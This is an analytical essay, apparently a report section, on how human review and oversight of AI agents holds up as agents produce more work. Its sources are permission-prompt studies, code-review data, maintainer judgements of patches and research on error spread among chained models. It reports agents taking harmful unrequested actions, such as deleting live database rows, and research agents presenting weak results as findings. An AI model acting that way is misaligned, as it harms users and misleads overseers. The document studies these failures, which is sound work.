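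The experts in these tests were also simulated. Zhang and colleagues based the shape of the curve on psychological research, but they did not fit it to people reviewing an AI system's work. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the typical load was 50. That case shows why fatigue is a concern, but a single case can't establish a reviewer's capacity or how quickly her performance declines beyond it.

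### What happened when people were tested

Two months after Turan's paper, Anthropic published results from 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

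Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Performance declined with the number of prompts, as it does in the models, but it started much lower, below even that of Turan's reviewer when she was most exhausted.

If those rates held in ordinary work, finding the best escalation rate would achieve little, because reviewers would miss more than 80% of the dangerous actions sent to them, even at the start of a session. Raising the share that fresh reviewers catch would matter more.

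The rates might be better in ordinary work, because the testers were not protecting their own code and some may have cared mainly about finishing the task they were paid for. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. The company also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. Manual approval is no longer the starting mode in recent versions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

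Even if the decline is real, tiredness may not be the cause. After 50 harmless prompts, even an alert tester could miss more because of the low-prevalence effect. A break should help a tired reviewer but do little for one who has learned to expect harmless prompts, for whom planted test commands might work better. The term "approval fatigue" covers both causes, and this study can't separate them.

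### What a high approval rate means

People often cite approval rates as evidence that users have stopped paying attention. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

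An approval rate alone can't show how well users catch dangerous commands. Suppose an agent asks two users to approve 1,000 commands each, 10 of them dangerous. One user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless commands she would rather the agent did differently. The other refuses one dangerous command and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of commands, but the first has a hit rate of 100% and the second 10%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have made better requests or a different mix of people may have been using it.

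Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of prompts, according to Anthropic. So they do read some of what the agent shows them. But the gap could arise even if users read every prompt as carefully as every plan, because a plan contains many more choices that a user might dislike, and rejecting it early is an easy way to change direction.

A prompt may also give the user too little information to judge a command. In one case adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code base. The agent listed matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The command fit the request, and the user would see the problem only if she noticed that it affected the shared copies as well as her own.

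There is some direct evidence that users approve harmful actions in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. A language model graded the sessions, and the share in ordinary use must be much lower because these had already been flagged.

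Quick approval is often a reasonable choice. If a command is easy to undo, the user may lose less by correcting an occasional mistake than by studying every request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took through the company's programming interface appeared to be irreversible. Quick approval becomes a problem when the user doesn't slow down for those few actions. The study with paid testers suggests that most people don't, even though the command in it was clearly dangerous.

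Randomising an agent's recommendations can also help show whether people agree because a request is sound or because they defer to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The quality of the advice can't explain this, because the favoured options were on average no better than the others.

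The trial suggests that an expert's approval often adds little independent judgement, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a human decision because it is supposed to be independent. The trial doesn't measure how many faults the analysts would have caught, since the choices were matters of judgement and agreeing was not necessarily a mistake.

### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's autonomy study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

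Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would relieve the bottleneck, because the agent no longer waits for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. The rise is large in relative terms, but even experienced users don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

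Some of the rise in interruptions may have little to do with vigilance. A user who has turned off approvals can only correct the agent by interrupting it, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more guidance. People who dislike working this way may give up long before their 750th session. In a large sample of interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption is therefore not a reliable sign that someone has caught a fault.

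Watching also gets harder as tasks become more complex. On the programming interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when there are more steps. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But these questions only help with problems the model detects, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

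Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would profit from lighter requirements, but the results with paid testers give some support to its doubts about approval prompts. The case for relying on interruption instead is weaker. As Anthropic acknowledges, software is unusually easy to test and correct before release, so interruption may work less well in other fields. The study measures how often users interrupt, but not how many harmful actions they stop in time.

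## What happened to review when AI multiplied the work

A programmer who stops approving each of her agent's actions mostly puts her own work at risk. But when agents multiply her company's pull requests, her colleagues have to do the extra reviewing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set engineers a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached that target in the tenth month. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code.

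### Where the extra work went

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company coped mainly by handing review to AI programs. The share of pull requests that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. By the end, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests, so much of the new review was done by AI programs on code that AI had written.

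The human reviews that remained also contained less writing. Reviewers left a comment on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. The other human reviews were silent approvals, in which someone approves a change without writing anything. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of how many pull requests received each kind of human review, for every 100 that developers opened in early 2025:

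| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this count, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

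A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read the code and found it sound. But if reviewers had read everything as closely as before, and the code had been no better, their comments should have increased along with their approvals. They may have read less closely, or an AI program may have already made the comments they would have.

Changes labelled as AI-written also took longer to merge. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review, and then took about 20% longer to merge after it. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them but did not ask for more rounds of revision, so extra revisions don't seem to explain the delay. The comparison can't establish the cause, because developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to understand,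 and the number of lines is a poor measure of that difficulty.

Across the company, delays grew through 2025 and then eased. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to completion. Among pull requests on which a person had commented, this figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. In terms of the queue described in the previous section, the company reduced arrivals but did not get careful reviews back to their earlier speed.

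### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's usual statistics showed no sign that more bad code was getting through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

A steady merge rate, like a high approval rate, is weak evidence of quality. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones and reject nothing else. They reject 8 changes and merge 92, including 2 faulty ones. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 20 and reviewers catch only 40% of them, they still reject 8 and merge 92, but 12 of the merged changes are faulty.

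Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging. But a developer reverts a change only if she notices a fault, traces it to that change and prefers undoing it to patching it. When fewer people read the code, some faults may take longer to find. A security hole might go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never prompt a revert. The number of reverts also rose even though their share of pull requests fell. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times what they would otherwise have been, while pull requests were 1.8 times what they would have been.

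Bug fixes grew even faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level. Developers could have been clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-labelled change, the same developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code base, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature. Developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The test is coarse because it doesn't show whether a fix touched the same code, and it misses fixes by colleagues.

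Together, these measures indicate that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. They provide much less evidence about slow damage, and the records end only months after the largest increase in volume.

### How much more the company produced

Whether weaker human review was a price worth paying depends partly on how much the company gained. The number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, but AI need not have caused all of that. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output after she adopted the tools with her own output before:

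log(monthly pull requests) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + error

Here α is the developer's usual level, Adopted is 1 in months when she uses AI and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 in the months after the company announced its target. The estimate of β₁ was 0.354, which means using AI multiplied output by e^0.354, or about 1.42.

The comparison is fair only if, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as non-adopters' output. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption. But if some developers began working harder in the same month they took up AI, the comparison would still overstate the tools' effect.

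The answer changes a good deal with the method:

| Method | Average gain after adoption | Gain at the level of use in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The equation above, with accumulated use added for the last column | 42% | 72% |
| Same, but removing changes common to the whole company in each month | 22% | 46% |
| Comparing adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted (two versions) | 14% and 18% | not estimated |

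Neither estimate in the last row is statistically significant at the 5% level. The main difficulty is early 2026, when output rose steeply across the whole company. The stricter methods treat that rise as an effect of the calendar rather than of AI, although growing use of AI may well have caused it. Of the 113 supposed non-adopters in the comparison group, 36 had also produced at least one AI-labelled pull request. He and colleagues take 46% as their main estimate but are surer of its direction than of its size.

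That figure also includes any gain from reviewing less. The researchers deliberately counted the move to automated review as part of the effect of adopting AI, so the study can't show how much output would have grown if people had still reviewed 89% of the changes.

The company was also not typical. It put no cap on spending for AI tools, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The average gain was 44% in code bases created since 2022, but 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

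### From code to finished software

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

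The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone and then submit a pull request. Together, these tools raised the number of commits (sets of changes saved together) by about 180%, but the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only about 30%.

The two totals don't quite cover the same tools. The 180% includes commits by agents working alone, for which there is no estimate of the effect on releases. Without them the rise in commits is about 145%, which still leaves a large gap. For the other two kinds of tool, the gain shrinks at almost every stage:

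| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating or making design decisions, and having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that next stage grows by a factor of

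[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it. The parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. However large G becomes, the next stage can grow by a factor of at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. After the four remaining stages, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents raised releases by more than this, according to the paper, because they also help with the later stages.

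The model lumps all human effort together, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to review. The table gives a rough limit on colleagues' share, because for agents working alongside the programmer, the drop from 741% to 65% comes before she opens a pull request and so before any colleague reviews the code. Some of that drop may reflect the time she spends checking the agent's code herself, and some may only reflect that AI-written code is wordy.

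The gain shrinks from 65% when developers open pull requests to 20% in releases. Measured in ratios, this is a little more than half of the shrinkage between commits and releases. Review by colleagues could account for some of it, but so could testing, packaging and decisions about when to publish. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, because one release may contain a single fix and another a year's work.

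Review explains even less of what happened once software went on sale. By April 2026, about 100,000 new apps a month were reaching Apple's App Store, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024. But the number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a proxy for use, did not rise. Many of the new apps may have been poor, or users may never have found them. Chen and Stratton may well be right that code review holds back finished software at companies where a colleague must approve each change, but slow reviewers don't explain the whole gap between 180% and 30%.

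### What people reject after the tests pass

When a company skips human review, its loss depends on what the reviewers would have stopped. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to judge 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to solve real problems from open-source projects and automated tests check the results. Nearly all of the 296 had passed those tests.

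The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

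Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A company might reasonably accept the second group, at least in code it doesn't expect to keep for long. With the newer Claude models, more of the failures were of this milder kind.

The maintainers approved 68% of the old patches, so if those patches were all sound, they wrongly rejected about 32%. Standards may have risen since those patches were merged, and the maintainers rated most of them as nearly ready to merge. Even so, human reviewers reject some work over matters of taste, and another reviewer would have approved it.

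The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, so the share of rejected patches may have changed.

Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a pull request are often too strict for a benchmark, because someone wrote them to check one particular fix and they may reject a different one that works. METR did a small check of patches that had failed the tests and found this in one problem out of 27. For these projects, then, the tests rarely rejected good work but often passed work that a maintainer would have sent back.

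### When the work is research

Programmers can at least run tests before asking a person to look. Much research has no equivalent, because part of the task is to decide what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

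The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, which got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. In both cases the agent started in much the same direction as the human researchers, but dropped its ideas after testing them on small datasets it had hand-picked or made up. It then presented the weak negative results as findings.

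More checking by AI might not have helped, because the agents already had plenty of it. As instructed, they sent their drafts to another agent and to outside AI reviewing tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agent's own review process never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results without changing the research design, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

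Finding faults and getting them fixed are separate jobs, though people often treat them as one when they discuss review. The AI reviewers found many of the faults, but the agents did not act on those findings. In a company where AI programs review 84% of the changes, what happens after a program raises an objection matters as much as finding the fault, including whether anyone can insist on a proper repair.

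The evidence is thin, since it comes from two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably did not cause them.

Blind review would have removed one bias, but it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues got better-informed judgements by using reviewers who had spent months on the same question. But each review took days of an expert's time, so they could cover only two papers. An agent can produce another paper in a week for a few thousand dollars, and few people could review it this well.

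### How often people step in

The agents in that experiment worked for days without human help. In ordinary use, a person can step in before an agent goes far in the wrong direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over about six months, the company's own researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In the same report, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

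The figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it leaves out those that failed despite a person's help and those that failed because nobody stepped in. An AI program sorted the sessions into successes and failures, and OpenAI excluded those with an unclear outcome. As with the interruptions in Claude Code, a person may have intervened without catching a mistake.

Still, it suggests that agents often finish long tasks because someone is paying attention, and that this attention is getting scarcer. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. A researcher would need more than three working days for every one she has to watch each of her agents from start to finish. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress.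 People there still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and they now have far more results to assess.

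## How errors spread when models feed one another

When AI agents produce more than people can read, their output often goes to another agent next. How far a mistake spreads depends on how the models are connected. In a chain, each model passes its output to the next, and the work ends with the last one. In a loop, the output returns to the model that started it, so an error can go around many times.

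### Chains

Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole job is right 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If a check after each step repairs 80% of the errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the whole job is right 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time.

| Number of steps | Whole job right, no repairs | Whole job right, 80% of errors repaired |
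|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

With the check, a chain can be about five times as long for the same reliability. But this assumes that the check never damages sound work. Sound steps outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of damage matters. If the checker also spoiled 1% of the sound steps, the 20-step job would be right 67% of the time. If it spoiled a little over 4%, it would introduce as many errors as it fixed.

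A single inspection at the end would also give 82% if it found and repaired 80% of the errors. It would interrupt the work once instead of 20 times. But by then, an error made in step 3 would have influenced 17 later steps, and whoever repairs it may have to redo them all.

The assumption that steps fail independently is a strong one. If the model misreads its instructions at the start, many steps go wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, 5% of jobs go wrong at every step and the other 95% at none, so each step and the whole job are both right 95% of the time. At the other extreme, every job contains exactly one wrong step, so no job is right. The reliability of a single step is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the chain unless one also knows whether errors cluster. Clustering raises the share of perfect jobs, but it can make the check useless, because a checker that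 misreads the instructions in the same way will pass every faulty step.

The calculation also leaves out self-correction. A later step may expose an earlier error, for example when a program crashes and the agent looks for the cause. If each step has a 5% chance of spoiling sound work and a 20% chance of fixing faulty work, the share of sound jobs falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80% and stays there, whether the chain has 20 steps or 200. Something like this may explain why McCarthy's coding agents stopped collapsing on long runs, but he doesn't give the error and correction rates needed to check.

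### What text loses on the way

Unlike a crash, a fact that drops out when models pass a text along usually gives an agent no sign that something is wrong. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the children's game of telephone. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with that message, and so on for 100 passes. They ran 100 of these chains.

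The researchers tracked 26 facts and details in the article. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 passes. The text shrank to about 50 words and then held steady. The simple chain formula, which assumes the same risk at every step, would have been badly wrong here, because at the early rate of loss almost nothing would have remained by the end.

The city's name always survived and sums of money usually did, but quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within one to three passes. The original article quoted a councilman who voted against the plan and thought the budget was likely to increase. A reader of the final version would usually learn how much the city planned to spend, but not who objected.

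Some of this loss is what the researchers asked for, since a model told to pass on the important parts should leave others out. A company that needed the dissenting vote could tell its agents to keep it. The experiment also used only one model and one article, but earlier work found related effects in other settings. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reports that biases too small to matter in one output can build up over many passes and pull texts towards a common end state, more strongly for toxicity than for length. In the translation chains of *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), adding languages or models often increased the distortion, and the amount depended on the intermediate languages.

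Repetition can also make a text less extreme. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absurdly certain. On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 passes all were close to 4.4. The chain toned down overconfident claims, which is a kind of correction, but it also made tentative ones firmer, and it did both regardless of the evidence.

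A person at the end of such a chain can't easily recover the lost facts. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the final message about the libraries for a human reader, the number of surviving facts barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. People who read the original article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version. Readers rated the relayed version as less informative, so they had some sense that it was incomplete, but they could not have known what was missing without the original.

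Relayed text can also look better than it is. Readers rated the relayed sweetener passages as more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for a hesitant version and 0.9 for an assertive one. The difference may be due as much to the originals, which the researchers deliberately wrote in an odd tone.

A single change of instruction can alter a message more than 100 passes do. In a chain that relayed a worried post about changing jobs, 96% of the texts still read mainly as anxious after 100 passes. When the model then rewrote them for a human reader, that share fell to 27%, and most of the anxious posts became hopeful.

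### Loops and loop gain

In a loop, the output of the last step feeds back into the first. If each trip round the loop multiplies an error by *g*, known as the loop gain, an error of size *e* becomes *g*ⁿ*e* after *n* trips. At a gain of 0.5, ten trips reduce an error to less than a thousandth of its original size. At a gain of 1.1, ten trips multiply it by 2.6, and fifty trips multiply it by 117.

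When the gain *g* is below 1, any single error dies out, but the accumulated error can still be large. If each trip adds a fresh error of size *u*, the total settles at *u*/(1 − *g*), which is twice *u* at a gain of 0.5 and 20 times *u* at a gain of 0.95.

In 2011, two Amazon sellers produced a clear example using simple pricing rules and no AI model. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping.

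The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each set their price based on the other's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's calculation that bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589).

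That gain explains the prices very well. If profnath's copy had started at $35.54, about 45 rounds would have taken it to $1.73 million. Bordeebook's copy then cost about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would raise that to $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed.

Neither rule looks unreasonable on its own, since a seller may want to charge slightly less than a rival, or more than one. Someone who checked each new price against the seller's rule would have approved every one, because both programs were following their owners' instructions. The fault came from combining the two rules, neither of which used any information from outside the loop.

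A price cap in either program would have stopped the climb. If bordeebook's rule had included a maximum of $200, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66. A person could also have stopped it with little effort. If the price had started near $35 and someone had checked the listing every ten rounds, she would have seen a price of about $380 at the first check and needed no expertise to compare it with the used copies.

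The sellers could also have lowered the gain. If bordeebook had set its price as a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on its usual multiple of profnath's price and one-quarter on the $35.54 price of a used copy, the gain would have been 0.95. The prices would have settled near $183, still too high for most buyers. A human reviewer can lower the gain in the same way by bringing in facts from outside the loop.

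Models form loops when agents revise each other's drafts or write to a shared memory. Slower loops can also form when one model trains on another's output. These loops are harder to analyse than a loop between two prices, because an error in a text has no single size. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) instead counts how many agents in a group have adopted a false statement that the researchers planted with one of them. A reproduction factor, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, serves as the loop gain. When it exceeds 1, a single planted error can spread rapidly through the group.

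An agent is more likely to adopt an error when several other agents repeat it. If each of them has a 20% chance of getting the agent to adopt a false statement, five of them together have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance. The five may all have taken the statement from the same source, in which case their agreement is no evidence that it is true.

### When correction comes too late

A correction can itself cause trouble if it rests on old information. For example, one model forecasts a shop's sales, another orders stock, and a manager corrects the standing order when the shelves are too full. Let *x*(*t*) be the excess stock in round *t*. In each round she removes a share *k* of the excess shown in her latest report, but the report is *d* rounds old:

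*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *d*)

The table shows what happens when an excess of 100 units appears in round 0 and she corrects 80% of whatever the report shows. Negative numbers are shortages.

| Round | Fresh report (*d* = 0) | One round old (*d* = 1) | Two rounds old (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
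| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |

The manager responds to the report in the same way in all three columns. With a fresh report, the excess soon disappears. If the report is one round old, she keeps cutting after the excess has gone, causes a shortage, and then overcorrects for it, but the swings slowly die down. If it is two rounds old, the swings grow, and by round 10 the excess is more than twice the original.

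The error dies out only if *k* lies between 0 and an upper limit that shrinks as the delay grows. For a delay of *d* rounds, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). This is 2 when the report is fresh, 1 when it is one round old, 0.618 at two rounds, about 0.28 at five and about 0.15 at ten.

Here an uncorrected excess would have stayed at 100. If the loop itself makes errors grow, the manager also risks making a correction so weak that it lets the error keep growing. With the Amazon loop's gain of 1.268, *k* must be more than 0.268 even when the report is fresh. If the report is two rounds old, *k* must lie between 0.268 and 0.55. Once the delay reaches four rounds, no value of *k* works, because any steady correction would be either too weak or too late, and the manager would have to stop the loop or cap it.

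Human review resembles this when people adjust something that carries over from one round to the next, such as a threshold or an agent's instructions. A team might read last week's replies from a customer-service agent, decide that it grants too many refunds, and tighten its instructions. If the next sample of replies also predates the change, the team may tighten them again, and the agent will start refusing refunds that customers are owed.

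Delays in reviewing separate items do not make corrections swing back and forth. If a programmer rejects a faulty pull request a week late, the fault may do harm in the meantime, but she rejects it only once.

An approval gate avoids the overshoot because the work stops while the reviewer decides, so she is correcting the current state of the system however long she takes. The work is delayed by the time she spends deciding. If the work can't stop, she can make smaller corrections. With a report that is two rounds old, a *k* of about 0.15 or less removes the error without overshoot, but slowly. She can also keep a list of corrections whose effects have not yet shown up in the reports, and subtract them before making another.

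### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

People often cite two numbers to show that errors spread through teams of agents. Kim and Liu (2026) reported in a Google Research blog post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that agents working independently "amplified errors by 17.2x". With an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results, the figure was 4.4. A reader could easily conclude that a team without an orchestrator fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

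The paper behind the post, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), does not support that reading. It compares a single agent with four ways of organising several agents: working independently, reporting to an orchestrator, debating as equals, or combining an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations, with nine models from three companies and six benchmarks, which test web browsing, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Each design had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

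A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average and failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that always failed would fail only about 1.9 times as often. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often as a single agent. Teams with an orchestrator failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same rate as a single agent. The paper reports a ratio of task error rates of about 1.1 to 1.3.

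Theory also rules out a ratio of 17. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a job split among *n* agents that make independent errors. If the job fails when any part is wrong, the team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. Most of the teams that Kim and colleagues tested had no more than four agents, so the limit for those teams would be four or less.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are instead meant to indicate how much extra computation coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in records of the agents' work. Even on that definition, the figures are hard to interpret, because the independent agents have by far the highest score even though they exchanged no messages and the paper records no coordination failures for them.

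The independent design also had no cross-validation, because the program that combined the agents' answers joined them without comparing them or taking a vote. The experiment therefore shows what happens when nobody reconciles the agents' work, but not how much better an orchestrator is than a simple comparison of their answers.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the amplification score helped predict performance. It was not a significant predictor once they included other measures, such as efficiency and the amount of communication (p = 0.658, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). The score did interact significantly with the success rate of a single agent (p = 0.022), which suggests that amplification may do more harm on tasks that one agent already handles well. But the researchers tested 19 predictors, and the interaction is not significant after correcting for that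 number. The lack of a significant main effect is also weak evidence that amplification doesn't matter, because each design had the same score on every benchmark, which left only five different values to analyze.

Checking looks less effective when factual errors are counted directly. The designs in which agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Agents lost information they had already established least often under the orchestrator, in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent.

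Checking also took more turns of reasoning, an average of 27.7 per task for teams with an orchestrator against 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a bottleneck that stabilises the team's reasoning, so the trade-off in human review also appears when every participant is a model.

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. In financial analysis, an orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In Minecraft planning, independent agents lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%, and every other kind of team also did worse than a single agent.

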